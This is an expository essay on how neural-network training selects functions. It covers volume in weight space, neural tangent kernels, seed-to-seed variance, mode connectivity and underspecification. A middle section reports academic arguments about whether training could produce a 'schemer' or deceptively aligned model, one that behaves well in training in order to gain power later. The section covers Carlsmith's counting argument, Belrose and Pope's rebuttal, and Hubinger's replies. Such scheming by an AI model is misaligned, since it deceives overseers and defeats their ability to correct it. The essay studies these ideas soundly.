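In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular simulation to measure volumes on four tasks. They found that the typical network with a low training loss generally predicted as well as one trained by SGD, or better. This advantage was smaller in wider networks. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the results differ from Peleg and Hein's because Yang and colleagues used much more training data. That would fit the trend in the table,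 but the studies also differ in their tasks and networks, so the amount of data may not be the whole explanation.

Gradient descent can find a fit that generalises worse than a typical one. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* attributes the delayed generalisation in grokking to optimisers trapping the network in fits that do not generalise, although typical fits do. The paper compares this to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as glass.

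### Equal accuracy is not equal functions

Most of these comparisons use test accuracy, so they would not show which function training selects even if the accuracies were equal. For example, Pakman and colleagues' g(A, Q) counts all networks with the same accuracies together, regardless of which images they get wrong.

Mingard and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because it compares the labellings themselves. SGD and the volume estimate had 913 labellings in common. There are only 101 possible scores on 100 images, so many of these labellings must have the same accuracy. For example, a labelling with exactly two mistakes could have any of 4,950 pairs of images wrong.

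Networks with equal accuracy can also differ in how they respond to more training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, on arithmetic tasks that both had learned. After further training on noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75 per cent. Their weights therefore differed in a way that affected further training, but they may have computed the same functions beforehand, because networks with different weights can compute the same function and still change differently under further training.

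### The volume around one trained network

Guess and Check is infeasible for a language model, but one can estimate the volume of the region around a trained model where the outputs stay nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights and measure how far the weights can move in a random direction before the output distribution changes by an average KL divergence of more than 0.01. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the region's volume, then convert that into the probability that a random initialisation would land there.

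For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Such estimates are usually too low, because a few long directions contain most of the volume and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by using information from the Adam optimiser to sample flatter directions more often.

They also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version whose training objective rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both versions had a low training loss, but the poisoned one generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, until the poisoning began to cause overfitting at around 30,000 steps.

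This supports a link between volume and generalisation, but it does not show that training selects by volume, because the method measures the region around a network that training has already reached. The method also measures only one region, whereas many separate regions may compute the same function.

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of the claim about training. In the strong version, training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior scaled by how well each setting of the weights fits the data. They think this is probably false for real networks. Even in a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent settles faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so the weights do not spread out as the posterior requires. The weaker version, which they find more realistic, covers only which low-loss region training ends in, with each region's probability proportional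 to its volume under the prior.

### Counting arguments for scheming

An argument about the risks of advanced AI depends on the same distinction between counting functions, measuring volume and predicting training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. The counting argument runs as follows:

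1. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, close to what its training rewards.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour during training would help with most of them.
3. So there are more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer among models that do well in training.
4. Without a reason to expect otherwise, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

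The last step of the argument assumes something about selection, that the number of possible models of each kind is a guide to which kind training finds. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways to be a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously but do not determine how likely it is.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Nearly all functions that fit a training set are wrong elsewhere, so counting them predicts severe overfitting, which does not happen. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, counting would have predicted about 50 errors on the 100 test images, but training runs averaged fewer than two. Belrose and Pope's premise is that training strongly favours some outcomes over others, so counting possible goals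 does not show which one training will produce.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should count weight settings or programs instead of functions. Under that count, simple functions make up a much larger share of the total, and counting no longer predicts overfitting. The argument for scheming then depends on whether schemers occupy more volume in weight space than other models that perform equally well, which nobody has measured. Success on ordinary test data does not settle this, because a schemer would also do well on tests that resemble its training.

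Hubinger's correction fixes the analogy with overfitting, but the argument still assumes that training favours functions that occupy more volume in parameter space. Peleg and Hein found that this assumption fails for small digit classifiers, where SGD reached much better functions than a typical network that fits the training data. Their result is not evidence for or against scheming, since a preference for wide margins between two digits has no obvious bearing on a model's goals. But it does mean that a volume estimate could not settle whether training would produce a schemer without evidence that training favours larger volumes in the models concerned.

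### Path dependence

Hubinger had earlier divided the problem by how much the course of training matters. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. Similar training processes produce much the same model when path dependence is low, but when it is high, early events such as the order in which a model learns two skills can determine the result.

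In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that models that only pretend to share their developers' aims could arise whether path dependence is low or high. For low path dependence, he assumes that training favours simple models overall. A deceptive model may be simple because it can have any simple long-term goal and work out from its knowledge of the world how to behave in training. For high path dependence, he assumes that what a model learns early tends to persist. If it acquires a flawed goal before it understands the purpose of its training, that understanding may improve its behaviour without correcting the goal.

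Evidence for the volume hypothesis supports the first premise only if training also follows volume. It also does not imply that separate runs agree. Guess and Check has no training path, yet in the two-weight example, two random fits give the same pair of test labels only 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas gradient descent that never stops gives the same pair every time. Disagreement between runs therefore does not show that early events in training decided the outcome, because it can also come from a random choice among several functions with substantial volume. Telling these explanations apart would require changing an early stage of training and checking whether the distribution of final functions changes.

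## Very wide networks: when variation between runs shrinks

Beyond the threshold, the reproducibility scores of image classifiers rose with width, even though widening a network adds dimensions to its zero-loss set along which separate runs could differ. A wide network adds up the outputs of many units with random starting weights, and the more units there are, the less the total depends on the particular weights drawn.

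The earlier ReLU example illustrates this. Its training inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both targets were 1. With two units and very small starting weights, the prediction at (1, −1) was about 1 or 0, depending on the signs of those weights. Now suppose the network adds the outputs of m units whose starting weights are very small and have random signs. Training raises all the first weights that start out positive by the same amount, until they add up to 1. It does the same for the second weights.

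At (1, −1), the two weights of a unit that learned from both examples nearly cancel, and a unit that learned only from (0, 1) outputs zero. The prediction therefore comes almost entirely from units that learned only from (1, 0). These are about half of the units that learned from (1, 0), so the prediction is about 0.5. With 100 units, it averages 0.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 between runs. With 10,000 units, it averages 0.503, with a standard deviation of about 0.0065, even though the zero-loss set around the endpoint has grown from 198 to 19,998 dimensions. The seed decides the signs of each unit's weights, but in a wide network each combination of signs occurs in about a quarter of the units, whatever the seed.

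### The neural tangent kernel

For networks of any depth, one can calculate the learned function exactly in the limit of infinite width, provided the weights barely move during training. The calculation starts from the effect of a single step of gradient descent. Under the squared-error loss used for linear regression, a small step with learning rate η changes the output at any input x by approximately

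η Σ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the training examples. The function K is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₖ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₖ),

where the sum runs over all the parameters θₖ. It measures how much a step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. In linear regression the derivative with respect to each weight is just the matching feature, so K(x, x′) is the dot product of the two inputs and never changes. In a neural network the derivatives depend on the parameters, so the kernel depends on the seed and changes during training.

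Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. In this limit, the kernel also stays constant during training.

With a constant kernel, the rest is linear algebra. Let f₀ be the network's function before training, X the training inputs, K(x, X) the row of kernel values between x and each of them, and K the table of kernel values between all pairs of them. Each step multiplies the list of training errors by I − ηK, where I is the identity matrix. If K is invertible and η is small enough, the errors shrink to zero, and η times their sum over all steps is K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)), by the formula for a geometric series. Multiplying this by K(x, X) gives the total change at x,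 so the trained network predicts

f(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y + f₀(x) − K(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X).

This is the solution that over-parameterised linear regression reaches when its features are the derivatives at initialisation. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that a real network's output stays close to this linear model's throughout training, and that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1 over the square root of the width.

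A small example shows why the kernel varies less between seeds as the network gets wider. Take one hidden layer of m ReLU units without biases, and let the output be the sum of aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x) divided by √m, with all weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input of length 1, K(x, x) is an average over the units, where an active unit contributes ReLU(wⱼ·x)² + aⱼ² and an inactive one contributes zero. Across seeds, K(x, x) has mean 1 and standard deviation √(3/m), which is 0.17 for 100 units and 0.017 for 10,000.

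Training hardly changes the kernel either. If the only training example is an input of length 1 with target 1, and the output starts near zero, training changes each aⱼ by about ReLU(wⱼ·x)/√m. With 10,000 units, an active unit's aⱼ changes by around 0.01, while its starting value is typically about 1. These many small changes add up to a large change in the output, but each is too small to have much effect on the derivatives that make up the kernel.

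### What the seed still decides

The first term of the formula, K(x, X)K⁻¹y, is the same for every seed. The other two terms come from the initial function f₀ and cancel exactly on the training inputs. Elsewhere, they leave the part of f₀ that kernel regression cannot predict from f₀'s values on the training inputs. That part is random and does not shrink with width, because dividing by √m keeps the initial outputs at the same typical size.

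The table gives the result for the one-example network at infinite width, for new inputs of length 1.

| Angle from the training input | Average prediction | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.68 |

An infinitely wide network can therefore have a fixed kernel and still learn a different function from each seed. Jacot and colleagues trained twenty networks on four points on a circle, ten with layers of 50 units and ten with layers of 1,000. The spread of the learned functions was similar at both widths and close to the spread predicted for infinite width. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of their outputs followed the formula throughout training.

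The formula also helps test whether training selects functions by volume. If training adjusts only the output layer of an infinitely wide network, the final functions have the same distribution as random networks that happen to fit the data, which is what Guess and Check would produce. Lee and colleagues show that the two distributions generally differ when training adjusts every layer. In their experiment, they were similar but noticeably different. In the one-example network, the average prediction at 90 degrees would be 0.32 if training adjusted only the output weights, compared with 0.16 when it adjusts every layer.

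### Scalings that remove the initial function

The simplest way to remove the f₀ terms is to keep a copy of the untrained network and train the difference f(x) − f₀(x). Another way is to start the hidden units in pairs that cancel each other, as in the earlier argument about perfect fits, which makes f₀ zero everywhere. Either way, the infinite-width prediction is K(x, X)K⁻¹y for every seed.

Another method, the mean-field parameterisation, divides the output by m instead of √m and raises the learning rate in proportion to m so that training does not slow down. In the one-example network, the standard deviation of the initial output is then 0.07 with 100 units and 0.007 with 10,000, so f₀ approaches zero as the network widens. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, use a version for deep networks that they describe as equivalent to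 the maximal-update parameterisation. Engineers can also apply the maximal-update parameterisation to convolutional networks and transformers.

Dividing by m also makes each unit contribute so little to the output that its weights must change by an amount that does not shrink with width. The hidden units come to respond to different aspects of the input, and the kernel changes during training. Researchers call this feature learning, as opposed to lazy training, in which the weights barely move and the kernel stays fixed.

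| Output scaling | Initial function | Movement of each unit's weights | Spread between seeds at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by √m | same size at any width | shrinks as 1/√m | remains away from the training data |
| Divide by √m, subtract f₀ | zero | shrinks as 1/√m | none |
| Divide by m | shrinks as 1/√m | does not shrink | none |

The kernel formula does not apply when the network learns features, but the infinite-width limit is still deterministic. A network with one hidden layer computes an average over its units, so its function depends only on how the weights are distributed across them. Two seeds draw different samples from the same initial distribution. With enough units, the weights in both samples are distributed in practically the same way, and gradient descent then changes both distributions in the same way.

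These limits remove only the variation caused by random initial weights. The order of the data can still make feature-learning runs differ, and the training procedure still affects the learned function.

### How much of the benefit of size is reduced variance

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, measured how quickly the variation between runs shrinks as networks get wider. They trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers to classify 10,000 handwritten digits as odd or even, after reducing each image to ten numbers. Each run trained for up to two million steps with a squared hinge loss. Every step used the whole dataset, so the 20 runs at each size differed only in their initial weights.

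The predicted rate follows from the kernel, which averages over the units in each layer, so its random part shrinks as 1 over the square root of the width. In a network of fixed depth, the number of parameters N grows as the square of the width, so the random part shrinks as N^(−1/4). The kernel's change during training shrinks faster, as N^(−1/2), so its randomness at the start of training is the main source of variation at large sizes. The learned function should vary between runs by a similar amount, and the measured differences between a run and the average of all runs did fall as N^(−1/4). At this rate, halving the differences takes four times the width, or 16 times the parameters.

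The effect on test error is proportional to the square of these differences. For squared error this is exact, because the average error of a single run equals the error of the averaged prediction plus the variance between runs. For classification, Geiger and colleagues argue that each run shifts the decision boundary slightly to either side of its average position. If that position is close to the best one, the effects of small shifts in opposite directions roughly cancel, leaving an increase in error proportional to the square of the shifts. The extra error of a single run should therefore fall as N^(−1/2). When they fitted the exponent to the data, they got −0.42, close to the predicted −0.5.

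The test error of single runs peaked at the threshold and then fell slowly as the networks grew. The fitted curve for large networks gives an error of about 6.6 per cent with 100,000 parameters, 5.9 per cent with a million and 5.4 per cent in the limit of infinite size. But when Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks, the error was nearly flat above the threshold. Most of the benefit of extra size in this experiment therefore came from reduced variance. Each run came closer to the average function, which itself improved little.

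With this scaling, variation cannot decline indefinitely as width grows, because the f₀ terms do not shrink. Geiger and colleagues argue that these terms were negligible at the sizes they tested because their 10,000 training points were so close together. Subtracting f₀ did not change their results qualitatively.

Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels per layer, just above the threshold, scored between 67 and 72 per cent. The best single networks, with 1,280 channels, had a mean accuracy of about 77.5 per cent. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks with 40 to 64 channels raised accuracy to between 80.5 and 80.7 per cent, which was better than any single network and slightly better than averages of much wider ones. Lower variance cannot explain the advantage over averages of wider networks. They suggest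 that the kernel's evolution during training, which is stronger in narrower networks, may help.

### Networks that learn features

Practical networks often learn features, so results for lazy training might not apply to them. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *Perspective*, report that in both lazy training and feature learning, variation between runs falls as N^(−1/4) and averaging runs removes the peak in test error. Lazy training usually predicted better for fully connected networks, and feature learning predicted better for convolutional ones.

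Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested larger models with the maximal-update parameterisation in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of different widths on images or text, mostly showing each example only once, and compared their losses and their outputs on individual test examples. As width grew, the outputs moved steadily closer to those of the widest network. Two runs close to the same limit must also be close to each other, and the variance between seeds fell in proportion to 1/width.

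The width that networks needed to behave almost like the limit depended on the task. For one full pass through a set of five million small images, 128 channels were enough. For four passes through ImageNet, a large set of photographs in many categories, networks needed about 512 channels. Transformers trained for one pass on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000. Large language models have widths in this range, and GPT-3, from 2020, had widths of up to 12,288.

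Early in training, the fluctuations in loss from individual batches were also the same across widths. This supports the view that extra width removes the effect of the initial weights but not the effect of the data order.

Vyas and colleagues found that an average of many narrow networks performed worse than a single wide one, the opposite of what Geiger, Jacot and colleagues found. The gap was larger on harder tasks, and reduced variance explained only a small part of the benefit of width. The two results probably differ because the networks were at different stages of learning. The digit classifiers had already fitted a small dataset, whereas the networks of Vyas and colleagues were still learning from new examples, and the narrow ones learned more slowly. In a simplified model, Vyas and colleagues traced this slower learning to the kernel. In narrower networks, more of the task lay in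 directions that training learns slowly, and averaging over seeds cannot correct that because all the seeds share it.

When Vyas and colleagues repeated a small dataset many times, their results moved closer to the earlier ones. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, the variance between seeds was much larger, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones.

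Feature learning can make runs more alike. In networks with one hidden layer, Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated that it reduces the variance of the final kernel and predictions. On CIFAR-10, they found that convolutional networks varied less between seeds when they learned features more strongly. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) reported that finite networks stayed close to the infinite-width theory under the maximal-update parameterisation. Networks with the lazy scaling did not behave consistently across widths.

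### How wide is wide enough

No fixed width guarantees agreement, because the width needed grows with the amount of data. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks to reproduce polynomials, using 20 random datasets and 20 initialisations for each setting. They subtracted f₀, so the differences between seeds came from the kernel. On this task, the error of an infinitely wide network falls as 1/P², where P is the number of examples, while the variance between seeds is proportional to 1/width. The two are equal when P is roughly proportional to the square root of the width. Beyond that point, most of the remaining error comes from variance between seeds, and more data barely reduces a single network's error.

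Doubling the data requires about four times the width to keep the random seed's share of the error the same. Feature learning delayed the point at which the seed dominated the error, but the seed still came to dominate. The rule depends on how quickly error falls with more data, so it may not hold for images or text. *Adaptive kernel predictors* also notes that when width is comparable to the number of examples, the kernel is still substantially random under either scaling.

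Longer training also moves finite networks away from the limit. On ImageNet and text, Vyas and colleagues found that narrow networks matched wide ones at first and then fell behind, and that wider networks kept up for longer. They increased width while holding training time fixed, and they make no claim about increasing both together. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the extra training may cancel some of the agreement that extra width would bring.

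Bordelon and Pehlevan found that random variation in the kernel can build up sharply from layer to layer when feature learning is strong. A deep network may therefore need to be wider than a shallow one for its runs to agree as closely.

The learning rate also matters. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) examined three-layer networks with the usual parameterisation, for which the theory predicts that the input layer stops learning features as width grows. With the learning rate that worked best at width 256, the input layer kept learning features up to a width of about 1,024. After ten training steps, the predicted scaling appeared only at widths of about 2,048 and above.

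These estimates all concern the average size of the differences that random initial weights cause. In a finite network, training can also amplify a much smaller difference, such as a rounding error, until two runs that began almost identically produce different functions.

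## Why runs of one recipe differ, and where it shows

The seed controls a run's initial weights, data order, data augmentation and any dropout, but not the hardware's rounding errors. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding the first sum loses the 1, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often let the order of addition vary because this is faster.

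### One source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured each source of variation separately by training a 14-layer ResNet 100 times per source on CIFAR-10 with the other sources fixed. In another 100 runs, they fixed every source and changed one randomly chosen initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, typically less than a billionth.

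| What varied | Standard deviation of test accuracy, in points | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Last digit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add up, and the standard deviation with all four would be about 0.47 points instead of 0.26. They don't add up because, as the last row shows, training amplifies even the smallest change to nearly the full amount of variation, so any source that alters the weights at all has about the same effect. Similarly, two runs of a small language model disagreed on 17.3 per cent of predictions when their initial weights differed completely, and on 17.7 per cent when only the last digit of one weight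 differed.

The amplification needs a hidden layer. In a linear classifier, whose loss is convex, the same tiny change altered no test predictions. Adding one hidden layer made training unstable.

A tiny change to the initial weights also takes time to produce about as much disagreement as a change of seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, multiplied one initial weight of a small ResNet by 1.001. After 128 passes over the data, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with different seeds. In short runs the gap was wider, with 7.0 to 7.5 per cent for the changed weight and about 8.5 per cent for different seeds.

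Rounding errors do not always grow this much. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained image generators and scored them by how closely the statistics of 50,000 generated images matched those of real ones. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 between runs when all the random draws varied, and 0.22 when only the data order did. With every draw fixed, rounding errors still moved the final weights apart by 5 to 6 per cent of their length, but the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.05, less than the scatter from generating new images with the same network. The score describes a whole set of images, so individual images may have differed more.

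### How a tiny change grows

A tiny difference in initial weights can change the function learned by the earlier network of two ReLU units, trained to output 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the first unit starts at (0.1, δ), where δ is plus or minus one ten-billionth, and the second starts at (−0.1, 0.1), so the second learns only from (0, 1).

The trained network fits the training data perfectly whether δ is negative or positive, but its prediction at the new input (1, −1) differs. If δ is negative, the first unit outputs zero on (0, 1) and learns only from (1, 0). The units' weights end at about (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1), and the network predicts 1. If δ is positive, both units learn from (0, 1), and each supplies part of the output there. Their weights end at about (1, 0.45) and (−0.1, 0.55), and the network predicts 0.55.

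A deep network has many units and is trained on many examples, so some units are likely to be close to such a switching point at any time, and each switch changes the later updates. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, one pair of networks that differed in a single digit had test accuracies 0.18 points apart after one pass, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points.

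Large learning rates can add a second mechanism that makes runs differ. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports that in a three-layer ReLU network, the length of the final weight vector changed smoothly with the learning rate up to a point and erratically beyond it. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) analyses a minimal model in which starting points that lead to different outcomes can lie arbitrarily close together. Neither result shows how much of the variation in ordinary training comes from this mechanism.

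### When two runs settle in the same region

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used branching experiments to find out when the random draws stop affecting where training ends. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own data order and augmentation. They then measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two final weight vectors, which have weights

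αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1.

The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its ends. If it is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and we can think of them as lying in the same low-error region. Frankle and colleagues counted networks as connected if the barrier was at most two percentage points.

When the copies separated at the start of training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or the first 20 per cent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the barriers were the same when every copy received a full-length training run after separating, so the result is not explained by later-separating copies having less training left.

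In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness during training by giving both copies of a ResNet-20 the same data in the same order. The only difference was a single change to one copy's weights. At initialisation, changing one weight was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

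Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, using larger batches, and making the network wider and shallower all made training more stable. Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Combining the slower rise in learning rate with a wider, shallower network stabilised training more than either did alone, but a barrier remained between the two copies when the perturbation was made at initialisation. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so training only partly resembles textbook chaos.

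### What a barrier says about functions

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. The earlier network 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) computes the same function if its two units swap places. But halfway between the original and the swapped parameters, the network computes −ReLU(x − 0.5), so its output at x = 1 is −0.5 instead of 2. Reordering the units of one network to match the other removes this barrier.

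Kwok and colleagues recount that other researchers have reduced the barriers between independently initialised networks in this way. In their own experiments, where both copies started with almost the same weights, reordering did not reduce the barriers at all. They conclude that instability probably leads to different functions, not just different orderings. The conclusion is tentative because the matching method is approximate, and a better one might find an ordering that removes the barrier.

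The absence of a barrier does not imply equal functions either. The lines y = 2 and y = 2x both pass through the point (1, 2), as does every line whose parameters lie between theirs, but the two lines differ everywhere else. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images on which their two copies disagreed. For ordinary networks, this number hardly depended on when the copies had separated and showed no relationship to the barrier.

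When they repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 with most of its weights removed, the number did fall with later separation. Copies that separated at the start disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images, while copies that separated late enough to have no barrier disagreed on about 350. The later-separating copies were also more accurate, but not by enough to account for the drop.

Summers and Dinneen found that runs sharing the first 50 of 500 passes through the training data varied almost as much in accuracy as runs sharing none. Early training can therefore determine the region of weight space where a run ends up, while later random draws still determine many individual answers.

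### Different answers, nearly equal accuracy

Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 passes over the data each time. Average test accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To check whether the high-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

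The errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If these were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. A simulation that treats each image as a separate biased coin flip gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points for test accuracy, close to the measured 0.149.

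Jordan uses the small excess over independence to estimate how much the runs differ in accuracy on the underlying distribution, meaning an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimated standard deviation is 0.033 percentage points. Two runs can therefore disagree on about one image in twenty and still be almost equally accurate on new data. Rerunning this recipe and keeping the network with the best test score barely improves accuracy on new data.

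*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) replicates the result with a much faster recipe. In every setting, the variance on the underlying distribution was at most a fifth of the variance on the test set, although training took at most 20 passes.

### The calibration argument

Jordan explains the variation in test scores by a property called class-wise calibration. A recipe has this property if, among the inputs that a fraction q of its runs assign to a class, a fraction q belong to that class. For example, of the images that 30 per cent of runs label "cat", 30 per cent should be cats.

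With two classes, the argument is short. Take the inputs that a fraction q of runs label positive:

- By calibration, a fraction q of these inputs are positive, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are negative, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability q.
- The average error rate on these inputs is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- Whether a run gets one particular input wrong is a coin flip with variance q(1 − q), which is half the error rate.

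Let E be the recipe's average error rate and V the variance between runs on the underlying distribution. Averaged over test sets of n examples, the variance of the test error is then

E/2n + (1 − 1/n)V.

If E is 5 per cent, n is 10,000 and V is zero, the standard deviation of the test scores is 0.16 points. A calibrated recipe that makes mistakes must therefore give test scores that vary between runs, even if all the runs are equally good. It doesn't follow that V is small, but Jordan established this by measurement.

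Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, each made by a different split of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The formula predicted the variation almost perfectly. For k classes, the theorem gives only a lower bound of E/nk. In the main experiment, this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the measured value.

Calibration also implies that two runs disagree with each other as often as a single run is wrong. In the two-class case, both probabilities are 2q(1 − q) for a given input, and Jiang and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two rates are equal for any number of classes. The rates are easy to compare in Summers and Dinneen's results and in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). McCoy and colleagues started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further, 100 separate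 times, on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Networks | Average error | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 28.1% | 20.7% |
| BERT on MNLI | about 16% | 6.9% |

Only the first row comes close to equality. In the other rows, the runs share more of their mistakes than they would under calibration. All 100 BERT models answered the same 526 of 9,815 questions wrongly, whereas under calibration at least one run would almost always choose the correct answer. Some of these questions are probably mislabelled, and starting from the same BERT weights may also have given the runs common errors.

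Near-equal accuracy does not depend on exact calibration, though. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their accuracy on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of only 0.034 percentage points.

### When average accuracy varies too

Jordan's result holds only if training is stable and runs long enough. After four passes through the training data, the standard deviation between runs on the underlying distribution was 0.52 points. Doubling the best learning rate multiplied the variance on the underlying distribution by five.

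Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task, can be much less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Across runs, the standard deviation of performance on the underlying distribution was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so choosing the best of several runs would help only with the larger one.

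Some recipes produce two groups of results. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a recipe for fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples. Most runs score about 0.97, but about one in five falls below the required standard, and several of those do little better than chance. Almost no run scores near the average, which lies between the two groups. The seed also selected the training examples, so differences in the data may account for some of the variation, but such failures also occur when the training set is fixed.

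In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained image classifiers and time-series forecasters with 100 seeds for each of 186 experiments. The forecasters had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. A typical study uses three to ten seeds and could easily miss such runs.

### Equal scores, different behaviour elsewhere

Test images usually come from the same source as the training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked what happens on other inputs. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training source. These models may behave differently on data from other sources, just as different solutions of w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 agree at the input (2, 4) but differ at (1,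 0).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a training set that favours the wrong rule. For example, some photographs of skin lesions show ink marks that surgeons drew around suspicious lesions. The marks help to predict the labels, so every run should learn to use them and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With underspecification, the data favour neither the right rule nor the wrong one, and the runs fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues tested models from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records on inputs designed to reveal such differences. In every area, results on these inputs depended on arbitrary choices such as the seed, although ordinary test scores did not.

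McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models that differed only in the data order and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary MNLI questions. They then tested the models on sentence pairs with the same words in a different arrangement. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentence, so the large differences were confined to a question that the training data had left open.

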